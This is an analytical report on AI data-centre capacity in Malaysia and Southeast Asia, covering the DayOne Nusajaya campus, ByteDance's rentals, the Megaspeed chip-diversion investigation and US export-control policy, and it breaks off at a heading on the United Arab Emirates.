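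Almost half of the 473 megawatts is a projection for buildings 7 to 10, which looked mostly complete in April 2026. Epoch AI assumed they would take three months to finish and three more to reach full capacity. DayOne's figures make this plausible. At the end of January it had 390 megawatts in service in Johor, mostly at Nusajaya. By September it had about 962 megawatts in service worldwide, according to 智东西, which is enough to include all ten buildings.

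The biggest doubt is whether the campus is full of AI chips. Cooling equipment looks the same for GPUs as for ordinary servers that store and stream videos. If half of Nusajaya's power went to ordinary servers, the site would have about 290,000 H100-equivalents instead of 584,000. This matters because DayOne's biggest customer does a lot of ordinary computing.

Even at the lower figure, Nusajaya would be one of the largest known AI sites outside the United States and China, with about 12 times as much compute as JUPITER, the EU's most powerful public supercomputer.

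### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI lists the owner of Nusajaya's chips as unknown, but it is almost certainly not DayOne. DayOne is a colocation company, so its customers install and run their own servers. Young and Loke report in *Singapore data centre operator DayOne opts for US IPO* (2026) that most customers sign long contracts, usually for 10 to 15 years, and have to pay for the space whether they use it or not.

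DayOne's accounts support this. Its total assets were $12.8 billion at the end of June 2026, including all its sites and everything it was building. If Epoch AI's estimate is roughly right, the computing equipment at Nusajaya alone will have cost nearly that much.

DayOne depends heavily on one customer. Its filing says a technology company with a leading global short-video platform provided 69.4% of its revenue in 2025 and 69.2% in the first half of 2026, according to 郑 (2026), in *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？* ("ByteDance props up nearly 70% of its business"). The filing doesn't name the customer, but the news site The Information identified it as ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which fits the description. McKinsey's *Beyond the spillover* calls ByteDance the anchor tenant of many colocation sites in Southeast Asia.

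According to The Information, as of September 2026 ByteDance had committed to renting 838 megawatts from DayOne in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland. The stated uses are video services and e-commerce transactions. Oracle was DayOne's second-largest customer, with about 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

No public document links ByteDance or Oracle to particular buildings at Nusajaya, but their shares of DayOne's revenue allow a rough guess. At the end of June, DayOne was charging customers for 666 megawatts worldwide. If revenue is proportional to power, ByteDance was paying for about 460 megawatts and Oracle for about 100. Oracle also uses DayOne buildings on the Indonesian island of Batam, where Epoch AI counted 72 megawatts in April. That would leave little for Oracle in Johor, so most of Nusajaya is probably rented to ByteDance.

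This is hard to reconcile with a campus full of B300s. US rules bar Nvidia from selling Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, to Chinese customers, as King (2026) notes in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. If ByteDance rents most of the halls and the rules have worked, there are two likely explanations. ByteDance may run mainly ordinary servers there, in which case Epoch AI's estimate of the compute is too high. Or another company may own the GPUs in the halls ByteDance pays for and rent ByteDance the computing power.

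ByteDance has planned at least one arrangement of the second kind. In March 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 500 Nvidia systems in Malaysia with roughly 36,000 B200s, equivalent to some 83,000 H100s. Aolani would buy the servers from the manufacturer Aivres for about $2.5 billion. It was then running only about $100 million of hardware, so it would have had to grow about 25-fold. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) presents the deployment in its headline as already under way, but The Manila Times' *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips* (2026) makes clear that it was still a plan.

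Oracle is another possible go-between. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote in *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* that Oracle's relationship with ByteDance had triggered Johor's rise as the world's second-largest AI hub. This is their judgement, not something Oracle has disclosed.

### How much Chinese companies rent

Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, on capacity leased from non-Chinese operators, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by TechSpot. People with knowledge of the deployments told the newspaper that the move abroad had accelerated after April 2025, when Washington tightened controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. The Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives rented about 300 Nvidia servers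 there, according to Asia Times. At the usual eight GPUs per server, that is about 2,400 chips, a very small operation compared with ByteDance's plans.

This kind of renting was generally legal until the US rule of November 2026 on remote access. The export rules restricted where chips could go and who could buy them, but not necessarily who used them, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026). Smuggling is a separate matter, though the two can involve the same landlord. A unit of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation over where its Nvidia chips went, rented 18 megawatts from DayOne in Malaysia, according to ChinaTechNews' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026).

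Nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent worldwide, but King puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is all the compute that cloud companies could have had left after supplying the leading American AI developers, so it is a ceiling rather than a realistic estimate. The lower figure adds up the deals that journalists and companies have reported, and King thinks the true total is probably close to it. Some of those deals may not have been carried out yet, while other deals have surely gone unreported.

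China had about 10%, or 1.5 million, of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Another 670,000 would raise the compute available to Chinese companies by about 45%. Malaysia accounts for a sizeable but unknown part of the 670,000. If the B300s at Nusajaya exist and ByteDance uses most of them, that campus alone could account for most of King's lower figure.

A lot of Chinese activity in Malaysia is unrelated to export controls. Alibaba's cloud business opened a data centre there in the late 2010s to serve local companies, and many Chinese firms store data there from their overseas shopping and video apps, as The Star's *How Malaysia’s data centres became the engine powering China’s AI ambitions* (2025) describes. ByteDance helped launch a three-building complex in Johor in 2022, before most companies were rushing to buy AI chips, so its presence doesn't by itself show that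 it wanted to get around the rules.

Lists of data-centre owners and operators reveal little of this demand. Richardson and colleagues found that projects involving Chinese companies in any role made up only 0.3% of the value of AI projects outside the United States, and concluded that these companies had little visible influence over AI infrastructure abroad. Their data end in 2024, before most of Nusajaya opened. Tenants are also easy to miss because landlords often keep their names secret. To find out how much compute Chinese companies use, a government would have to see the rental contracts.

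### YTL and a site with a known owner

By contrast, YTL Power, a Malaysian utility group, owns its site at Kulai, also in Johor, and sells computing under its own name, YTL AI Cloud. It worked with Nvidia to equip the data centre, which opened in October 2025 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems, each holding 72 B200-class chips, according to *YTL Power completes first Nvidia-powered AI data centre in Johor* (Choy, 2025). YTL says it will host AI services for the Malaysian government and public.

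YTL hasn't said how many chips it has. The park's planned capacity rose from 600 megawatts in 2025 to 1.2 gigawatts by August 2026, when YTL also agreed to develop a campus of 1.3 to 1.5 gigawatts with the Johor state government's property company (w.media's *YTL Power and JLand to partner* (2026)). These are plans for the whole park, and the part with Nvidia chips could be much smaller.

For a government that wants to restrict compute, Kulai is still the easier site to deal with. One Malaysian company controls the building and sells the service, so it knows its customers and Malaysian officials can ask for their names. At Nusajaya, DayOne knows who pays for the halls but may not know who is using the servers, because its tenant could be renting the computing to another company.

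A third builder, Racks Central of Singapore, plans a 510-megawatt campus in Johor that will use only Nvidia GPUs. Its chief executive, Bobby Wee, expected the first phase to be ready by the end of 2026 (Yong, 2026, *Johor set to host Southeast Asia’s first AI factory campus*). The $6.7 billion budget is close to Epoch AI's rate for construction alone, but only about a third of what the campus would cost with chips, so Racks Central's customers, or a company acting for them, will presumably have to buy the GPUs.

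### What Malaysia gains and what it gives up

Data centres are now large enough to affect Malaysia's economic statistics. They helped services grow by 5.9% and construction by 6.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *What the numbers tell us about Malaysia's data centre boom* (2026). In the first quarter, the government approved 33 data-centre and cloud projects worth about $8.5 billion.

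Data centres create few permanent jobs. AMRO estimates that most employ only 30 to 50 people once they are running. Even if each of Nusajaya's ten buildings had 50 workers, that would be one job for every $36 million invested. Construction and maintenance employ more people, but the construction jobs end once the centres are built. Skilled staff are also hard to find because many leave, particularly for Singapore, where wages are higher.

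AMRO estimates that only about 30% of the investment becomes income in Malaysia (domestic value added), mostly for builders and producers of cement, steel and glass, because nearly all the equipment is imported. For an AI site, even 30% seems too high. Servers and networks make up about two-thirds of Epoch AI's standard cost, and the remaining third includes cooling units and generators that Malaysia also imports.

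The share rises to about 70% once a data centre is running, because its main expenses are rent and utilities. This may also be too high for a site like Nusajaya. DayOne is based in Singapore and most of its shareholders are foreign, so the profit it makes on rent leaves Malaysia, and the GPUs' owners collect the income from renting them out. Malaysia's steadiest gain is probably the money paid for electricity.

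That makes the power supply both a source of income and the main limit on growth. By December 2024, data centres had applied for over 11,000 megawatts, about 40% of Peninsular Malaysia's generating capacity. The utility plans to add 6 to 8 gigawatts of gas power by 2030 while it phases out coal. In June 2026, the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie found that Johor had enough generation for the near term but too few power lines and substations, according to TechRepublic. Wood Mackenzie also estimates that data centres could use about 40% of the state's electricity by 2035.

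Water is more contentious. AMRO calculates that every 100 megawatts of capacity needs about 4.2 million litres a day, the same amount that 10,000 people use. At that rate, Johor's 1,110 megawatts would need the same amount of water as about 110,000 people, and the full pipeline would need the same amount as about 850,000 people. These estimates are high because the rate applies to cooling that evaporates water, and many newer sites use less.

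The sources disagree about whether Malaysia can spare the water. Chandler calls the country one of the most water-stressed in the world, while AMRO ranks it among the least stressed in the region. AMRO's ranking fits Malaysia's heavy rainfall and plentiful rivers better. But rainwater must be treated and piped before use, and the national water regulator has warned of shortages within five years, partly because the infrastructure is old. The mayor of Johor Bahru, the state capital, said in 2025 that "we do not have enough water and power".

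Officials have become more selective as a result. Johor rejected about 30% of the applications it received between June and October 2024, mostly because the operators hadn't shown that they would use resources sustainably. In February 2026 Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that for one to two years the government had been limiting approvals for data centres that don't serve AI. Residents have protested in Johor and other states. Malaysia has also tightened its rules on the movement of chips, under pressure from the United States, and now monitors more closely how data centres use them.

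These powers make Malaysia an important partner for anyone who wants to limit compute. It can refuse a permit or a grid connection, and a tenant with a 15-year contract can't easily move elsewhere. But the government has favoured AI sites over other data centres, and it earns the most from them while they are running. It would have little reason to enforce a limit that emptied them unless other countries offered something in return.

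### Thailand and Indonesia

Malaysia had over two-thirds of the data-centre capacity under construction in Southeast Asia's five main economies, according to *Malaysia's gamble* (Simanjuntak, 2026). AMRO attributes Malaysia's lead to clearer rules and greater investor confidence in the country's courts. In Indonesia, by contrast, investors have to deal with many separate offices and often wait a long time for tax exemptions.

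Thailand's largest project also involves ByteDance. In 2026 the government approved TikTok's $24.8 billion plan to add servers, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). At Epoch AI's rate, that would pay for about 650 megawatts of AI data centres, though TikTok also needs many ordinary servers. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent already offer AI computing in Thailand through their cloud businesses.

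Indonesia's main AI cluster is on Batam, a short ferry ride from Singapore. DayOne's three buildings there had about 84,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026. A much larger campus, with 360 megawatts and up to 170,000 Nvidia chips, is due to start opening in early 2027 (BTW Media's *Firmus, Nvidia plan 360MW AI hub in Batam*). Its developer, Australia's Firmus, shelved a stock-market listing worth about $5 billion in October 2026 after investors worried about its debt and short record. The timetable may slip as a result. DayOne was considering a smaller or later listing that month. It had spent $3.1 billion on land, buildings and equipment in the first half of the year, about six times its revenue.

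Indonesia and Thailand appear to have room for tenants from Malaysia. Knight Frank put colocation vacancy at 20.5% in Jakarta and 23.3% in Bangkok. But much of that space probably couldn't hold modern AI chips. JLL says a rack of new GPUs can need more than 130 kilowatts, about 13 times as much as a typical rack five or six years ago, and older halls lack the wiring and cooling for that. If Malaysia alone restricted who could rent AI chips, Chinese companies would find it hard to move existing work across the border quickly. New projects could move more easily, since DayOne, Oracle and ByteDance already have sites or plans in neighbouring countries.

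## Megaspeed: an investigation into where exported chips went

Megaspeed, a neocloud based in Singapore, imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware into Malaysia and Indonesia from 2023 onwards. US officials suspect that some of it went on to China. On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department accused a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to divert servers to China on Megaspeed's behalf, according to Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Megaspeed denies breaking the law, and prosecutors have not charged the company.

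News reports about Megaspeed often merge two questions. One is whether chips left the data centres where they were supposed to stay and went to China, which would be diversion. The other is whether Chinese companies rented chips that never moved. A Chinese developer can do much the same work either way, but renting was generally legal until the US remote-access rule of November 2026.

### A company that grew very fast

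Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company and was called 7Road International until March 2023. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) describes business filings that show its assets growing from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from zero to $294 million. When a reporter visited its Singapore office on a weekday in 2025, only two employees were there, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*.

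It is also unclear from the accounts who paid for Megaspeed's assets. The company spent less than $1 million in cash on investments in 2024, while its assets grew by almost $3 billion, so it must have acquired most of the new assets on credit or with somebody else's money. That is common among neoclouds and doesn't imply a crime, but it makes the financiers important witnesses.

Estimates of Megaspeed's purchases have risen as journalists have found more records. The New York Times put them at nearly $2 billion in October 2025. Two months later, according to a summary published by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Bloomberg counted at least $4.6 billion of imports in Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. These contained 136,000 GPUs, more than half from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The largest figure, $13.3 billion, is for contracts and comes from Kagi News' *Megaspeed records show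 $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (2026), a machine-written summary of news reports. The contracts don't show that any hardware reached China, and some may never have led to a delivery.

If half of the 136,000 GPUs matched Nvidia's B200 and the rest matched the H100, Megaspeed imported

(68,000 × 2.3) + 68,000 ≈ 224,000 H100-equivalents.

That is about 8% of all the AI compute outside the United States and China in January 2026. Running the chips would take a little over 200 megawatts of IT power. A Megaspeed unit rented 18 megawatts from DayOne in Malaysia, less than a tenth of that. Megaspeed had other sites, so the comparison doesn't prove that chips are missing. But Tom's Hardware reported that US officials noticed a similar mismatch between Megaspeed's imports and the capacity of its disclosed data centres.

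Megaspeed rented Nvidia chips to the Chinese company Alibaba at many of its Southeast Asian sites, according to MEXC's summary. A customer that large gives Megaspeed a legitimate reason to buy a lot of hardware.

### Three governments and three sets of laws

The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives these dates. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers that US authorities had already asked for some records in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026).

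In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs service began their own inquiry into several companies, including Megaspeed, that they suspected of making false declarations when buying servers. They didn't know the Americans were also looking into Megaspeed until about four months later, on 24 June, when officials from BIS, the US export-control agency, came to check on the company. This account comes from *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), by Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs.

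On the day of the check, Singapore's police interviewed Megaspeed's then chief executive, Alice Huang, and impounded her passport. In February 2026 they concluded they had too little evidence to show she had committed an offence over the declarations. They also judged she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role, so they gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

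This outcome leaves open whether the servers stayed in Malaysia. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, so its police were looking for fraud under Singaporean law. They are still trying to find out whether the servers left Malaysia, and say they need records from other countries. The ministry complains that the American server maker Supermicro has given limited cooperation, and that US authorities have given little help despite repeated requests since July 2025.

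In a separate case over server purchases, Singapore had charged four people and four companies by July 2026. It charged a fifth person and two more companies in November (Singapore Police Force, *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case*, 2026). When the case began, Home Affairs Minister K Shanmugam said he didn't know whether Malaysia was the servers' final destination (Fortune, 2025).

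Malaysia has disclosed the least, although Megaspeed's main data centres are there. In March 2025 its trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that he had formed a task force to tighten the rules, according to Fortune (2025). Malaysia later said it continuously monitors compliance but declined to describe the scope of any investigation into Megaspeed, according to Thairath Online, citing Bloomberg.

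### The blacklist and the indictment

The case became much more prominent in November 2026, when Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive after revelations of an affair with Alice Huang, who is not a relative. He returned later that month. The affair raises questions about how carefully Nvidia vetted this customer, but it is not evidence of where the chips went. Kagi News reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche said prosecutors had found no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or Jensen Huang. Nvidia has received a subpoena, though it is not the focus of the export-control investigation.

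On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List. American companies now need a licence to supply them with anything the export rules cover, and officials will normally refuse to grant one. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the rule's stated reason, a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. Commerce didn't have to prove that any diversion had happened to list them.

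One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba replied that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues to protect its rights. This doesn't contradict the reports that Alibaba rented chips from Megaspeed, since renting isn't diversion.

The indictment of 8 December is more serious. It expands a case from March, in which prosecutors accused three men of conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Two of them, Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang, worked for Supermicro, which Liaw co-founded. The third, a broker named Ting-Wei Sun, signed a plea agreement in September. Liaw has pleaded not guilty.

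The new defendant is Shuwei Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company. Prosecutors allege that he financed server purchases and helped coordinate the servers' shipment to China, according to *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026). They also allege that Liaw arranged for a front company to buy more than 1,000 servers and ship them to Megaspeed, and that some contained Blackwell chips. An unnamed "Owner-1", whose career matches Alice Huang's, allegedly kept a leading role at Megaspeed after stepping down as managing director in November 2023. Prosecutors are investigating Alice Huang's alleged involvement but have not charged her.

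This is the strongest public evidence of diversion so far, because prosecutors describe particular orders, messages and people and will have to prove their account in court. It is still an allegation, and prosecutors will need to trace the servers beyond Megaspeed, because delivery to the company in Southeast Asia doesn't by itself show that they reached China.

### What Megaspeed and Nvidia say

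Megaspeed says it complies with the laws of all relevant countries, including US export controls. In November 2026 it said it had cooperated with US inspections and hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). It has also said that Alice Huang left in August 2025 and that no verifiable evidence supports the reports about its business.

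Nvidia first denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. The company later said it had found no diversion, Thairath Online reports. Since the indictment, Nvidia has said only that it is cooperating with the government.

*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia hardware after Nvidia decided to stop selling to it. This could happen even if Nvidia refused to sell to Megaspeed directly, because manufacturers and dealers may already hold servers with Nvidia's chips. A chip company's list of banned customers therefore works only if companies further along the supply chain apply it too.

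### What an inspector can learn by counting

An inspector who visits a data centre can count the servers, read their serial numbers and compare them with the seller's records. If the numbers match and the machines work, those chips are at that site on that day. This is solid evidence that they have not been diverted.

The inspector doesn't need to test every machine. At eight GPUs per server, Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs would fill 17,000 servers. Suppose that a tenth of the servers at a site were fakes, and the inspector picked 30 at random and ran a short computation on each. The chance of missing every fake would be

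0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%.

This kind of test matters because counting servers does not reveal whether they are genuine. *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports prosecutors' allegation that the defendants used replica servers to pass US inspections after the real ones had gone to China. The inspector also has to choose the sample, because a company that expects the visit could otherwise present only its genuine machines.

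A count is much less informative when chips are absent, because they could be in a warehouse, at another site or with a repair firm, or the owner could have sold them legally. DayOne has ended its contracts with the Megaspeed unit, so that unit had a legitimate reason to move servers out. Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips when they visited Megaspeed's data centres, according to MEXC's summary, while the customs records imply that the company had imported tens of thousands. The difference is suspicious, but the visits would have to cover every site at about the same time to show how many chips were missing.

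The American check in June 2025 probably settled even less. BIS agents carried it out with Singapore's police and interviewed Alice Huang, which suggests it took place in Singapore, but the servers had gone to Malaysia. Neither government gave a result in its statement. The check was also voluntary. American inspectors have no general right to enter a foreign data centre, so a wider count would need cooperation from Malaysia and the companies that own the buildings.

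Even a perfect count can't reveal who uses the chips. A server looks the same whether the customer is in Kuala Lumpur or Hangzhou.

### The records that would settle the rest

Most of the missing evidence is in documents, and no single government or company holds all of them.

| Records | Who holds them | What they could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers of chips and servers | Nvidia and server makers | Whether the machines at a site are the ones Megaspeed bought |
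| Customs and shipping documents | Singapore, Malaysia, later destinations and carriers | Whether servers left Malaysia, and for where |
| Leases and electricity bills | Data-centre companies and utilities | Whether Megaspeed had enough space and power for its chips |
| Payments and loan agreements | Banks and financiers | Who paid for the servers and who controlled them |
| Rental contracts, invoices and usage logs | Megaspeed and its customers | Who used the chips that stayed |

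Serial numbers are the most useful records because they connect the others. They have to cover individual GPUs as well as servers because, as Tom's Hardware points out, a GPU is much harder to trace once a manufacturer has built it into a complete system. Customs documents are weaker evidence because a dishonest exporter can write a false destination, so Singapore wants to compare its declarations with records from the countries where the servers started and ended up.

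Megaspeed's revenue can provide a rough check on how many of its chips were working. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, one GPU running all year brings in about $17,500, so the company's 2024 revenue of $294 million would correspond to about 17,000 GPUs. Its $3 billion of assets could have bought nearly 90,000 at the average price in the customs records. This gap doesn't prove diversion, since many chips may have arrived late in the year. Revenue for 2025 would be a better test because the company had had time to install them by then.

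Usage logs and contracts would mainly show who rented the GPUs. If they showed that Alibaba had used 100,000 GPUs in Malaysia throughout 2025, they would also be strong evidence that those GPUs had not gone to China. A company accused of smuggling therefore has good reason to disclose its Chinese customers, although the publicity may drive them away.

Megaspeed's census could help if the law firm checks serial numbers against Nvidia's records and lets US officials repeat the tests. A total from Megaspeed without the serial numbers would add little. Chips that can report their location would make some of this work easier, but they would not show who is using them.

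### Megaspeed's possible share of all diversion

The best recent estimate of the total is still Epoch AI's median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Part of the evidence for it is a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade.

At the average price of Megaspeed's imports, about $34,000 per GPU, that gap would represent

$3.2 billion ÷ $34,000 ≈ 94,000 GPUs.

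They would equal 94,000 H100s if they were all of that generation, and about 216,000 if they were all B200s. Both figures are below Epoch AI's range, so the median also depends on other routes or other evidence. Trade gaps can also have innocent causes, such as when goods pass through a third port and one country records them as exports to that port. The New York Times cites experts who think smugglers have moved "perhaps hundreds of thousands" of chips into China. This estimate fits Epoch AI's range but has no stated method, so it adds little independent support.

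Megaspeed's recorded imports equal about a third of the median estimate of smuggling. Even if every one of those chips had gone to China, which Nvidia's visits contradict, most of the smuggling would have involved other companies. The $13.3 billion in contracts could change this conclusion. If Megaspeed had received all that hardware by the end of 2025, with the same mix of chips, it would have had nearly 650,000 H100-equivalents, almost as many as the median estimate. Finding out how many of the contracts led to deliveries is therefore one of the most important tasks for investigators.

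The alleged shipment of 1,000 servers would equal about 18,000 H100s, or 3% of the median, if each server held eight B200s. The $2.5 billion of servers in the wider case might amount to 120,000 H100-equivalents, but some of them may also be among Megaspeed's imports, so the two figures shouldn't be added. US prosecutors are pursuing other networks too. By mid-November 2026, they had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

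Legal renting may matter as much as smuggling. King's lower estimate of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad is 670,000 H100-equivalents, almost the same as Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips. Both estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that even stopping all smuggling would have left Chinese companies with a large supply of foreign computing power.

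## Country quotas and the Gulf agreements: US chip policy from 2023 to mid-2026

Chinese companies rent computing in Malaysia partly because US law makes it hard for them to buy chips there. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to any company that is based in Country Group D:5, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the chips will be installed. D:5 is the US government's list of 24 countries under an arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The chip rules treat Macau the same way.

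That rule restricts buyers but doesn't limit how many chips a country may have. The Biden administration tried to add such a limit in January 2025. The Trump administration never enforced it and negotiated with individual governments instead, most importantly in the Gulf.

### Who counts as a Chinese buyer

BIS's first restrictions on AI chips, in October 2022, were based on destination, so a Chinese company could still have chips delivered to a subsidiary abroad. The 2023 rule closed that route. BIS presumes that it will refuse a licence to a Chinese company's subsidiary, even one in a friendly country.

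Suppose three companies want H100s for the same data centre in Johor. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary needs a licence and should expect a refusal. The Malaysian company YTL needs no licence, because Malaysia wasn't among the destinations that required one. A Singaporean cloud company that plans to rent every chip to ByteDance doesn't need one either, since it is the buyer and has no Chinese parent.

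From 2023, chips for the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia or Qatar needed a licence whoever bought them, which helps explain why data centres spread faster in Johor than in the Gulf. The Biden administration did grant some licences, which allowed Microsoft to accumulate more than 21,000 Nvidia GPUs in the UAE (Fortune, 2025).

A change of ownership alone can also change a company's status under the rule. DayOne would probably have needed a licence to buy chips for itself until it separated from China's GDS in 2025. Megaspeed, too, once belonged to a Chinese company. An exporter applying the rule has to find out who really controls its customer, which can be hard, as Megaspeed's accounts show.

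### A quota for most of the world

BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule required a licence for advanced AI chips worldwide, with exceptions. In effect, it sorted countries into three groups, according to a summary by Trade Compliance Resource Hub, a legal website.

| Group | Members | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Allies | The United States and 18 others, including Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, France and Germany | No quota |
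| Middle group | Most other countries, including Malaysia, Singapore, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India and Poland | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 |
| Embargoed countries | Country Group D:5 and Macau | Licences normally refused |

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so a middle-group country could receive

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 50,000 H100s over three years.

BIS could double the quota for a government that committed to protecting the chips in line with US security interests. DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor alone has an estimated 584,000 H100-equivalents, about twelve times Malaysia's basic quota and six times the doubled quota. Excluding the 34,000 that Epoch AI counted there before the rule appeared changes these ratios only slightly.

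The quotas would also have divided the European Union, since only ten of its 27 members were among the 18 allies. A large EU gigafactory must have at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would have been twice Poland's basic quota. The Nordic-Baltic group that wants to bid for a gigafactory would have had two sites in exempt countries (Finland and Sweden) and two in countries with quotas (Estonia and Latvia).

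### How Nusajaya could have been legal

Chips could also reach a middle-group country without using up its quota, most simply through small orders. A company could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The buyer had to own the chips itself, could not get them through a distributor and could not have a parent in D:5 or Macau. At that rate, about 115 companies would have needed three years to fill Nusajaya, so the exception suited universities and small firms. Sellers would also have had good reason to question orders from 115 new companies for delivery to the same campus.

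Larger sites would have needed an operator that BIS had approved in advance. There were two schemes. Companies from the United States or the 18 allied countries could apply to be "universal" operators, with one approval covering many countries, but could place no more than 7% of their computing capacity in any one middle-group country. To own everything at Nusajaya, a company would have needed

584,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 8.3 million H100-equivalents worldwide.

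In January 2026 the five biggest American owners had an average of about 2.1 million chips each, so the limit would have allowed each of them roughly 150,000 in Malaysia. Four companies of that average size could have filled the campus. Each company's limit would also have risen as it bought more chips elsewhere. The world's stock doubles about every seven months, and if these companies' stocks grew at the same pace, two of average size could have filled the campus by August 2026.

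The second scheme was for "national" operators, companies from anywhere except D:5 countries and Macau. Each could install the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s per country over two years. Two such operators could have filled Nusajaya, and Aolani Cloud's plan to install B200s for ByteDance would have used about a quarter of one operator's allowance.

The Diffusion Rule would therefore have allowed a campus of Nusajaya's size, but only if the US government knew who owned its chips. Approved companies would have had to meet security standards, some of them starting in January 2026, and BIS would have known which operator had which chips. This would have been a bigger change for Johor than the quota.

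The rule also restricted renting in part, by controlling the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Exporting the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations required a licence. BIS warned cloud companies that helping a customer from outside the allied group to train such a model carried a substantial risk of an illegal export, because the customer would probably want to take the weights home. A cloud company in Malaysia could still have rented GPUs to ByteDance for smaller models or for inference.

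One country's quota was enough to reach that threshold. If 50,000 H100s run at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, which is 990 trillion operations per second, the time needed is

10²⁶ ÷ (50,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 5 million seconds, or 58 days.

A country that put its whole quota in one data centre could have trained a model of that size in two months. The quota would have kept a country from becoming a large AI hub, but not from training one powerful model.

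### The case for quotas and the case against

The Biden officials behind the rule wanted the most powerful models to be trained in the United States and allied countries. They also wanted to stop chips and computing power from reaching China through third countries, and they expected governments to tighten security in return for a larger quota.

Megaspeed's record supports the second aim. Its imports into Malaysia and Indonesia probably totalled more than 200,000 H100-equivalents, over twice the two countries' combined basic quotas. Had the rule been in force throughout, Megaspeed would have needed BIS approval as a national operator, and an inspector would have asked who was paying for the hardware. But many of its imports came before anyone would have had to comply with the rule.

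Nvidia, Oracle and other companies fought the rule, arguing that it would burden ordinary cloud business with paperwork and drive customers to Chinese suppliers. Both Nvidia and Oracle had money at stake. Nvidia wanted to sell more chips, and Oracle is DayOne's second-largest customer. The argument about Chinese suppliers was weak in the short run, because China had so few good chips that its own companies were renting Nvidia's in Malaysia. It is more persuasive over ten years. A government that can't be sure of getting American chips has a reason to help a Chinese competitor improve, even if it buys few Chinese chips at first.

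A more basic flaw was that countries as different as Malaysia and Malta had the same quota. If just 100 middle-group countries had used theirs in full, they would have had 5 million H100-equivalents, nearly double what all countries outside the United States and China had in January 2026. The quotas allowed a lot of growth in total but very little in the places where companies wanted to build. They were also fixed for three years, while the world's stock more than tripled each year. A quota of 50,000 H100s was about 0.3% of that stock in January 2026, and at that pace it would be about 0.1% a year later.

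Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the requirements would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The rule's text stayed in the regulations, which later caused confusion.

### What the United Arab Emirates agreed to

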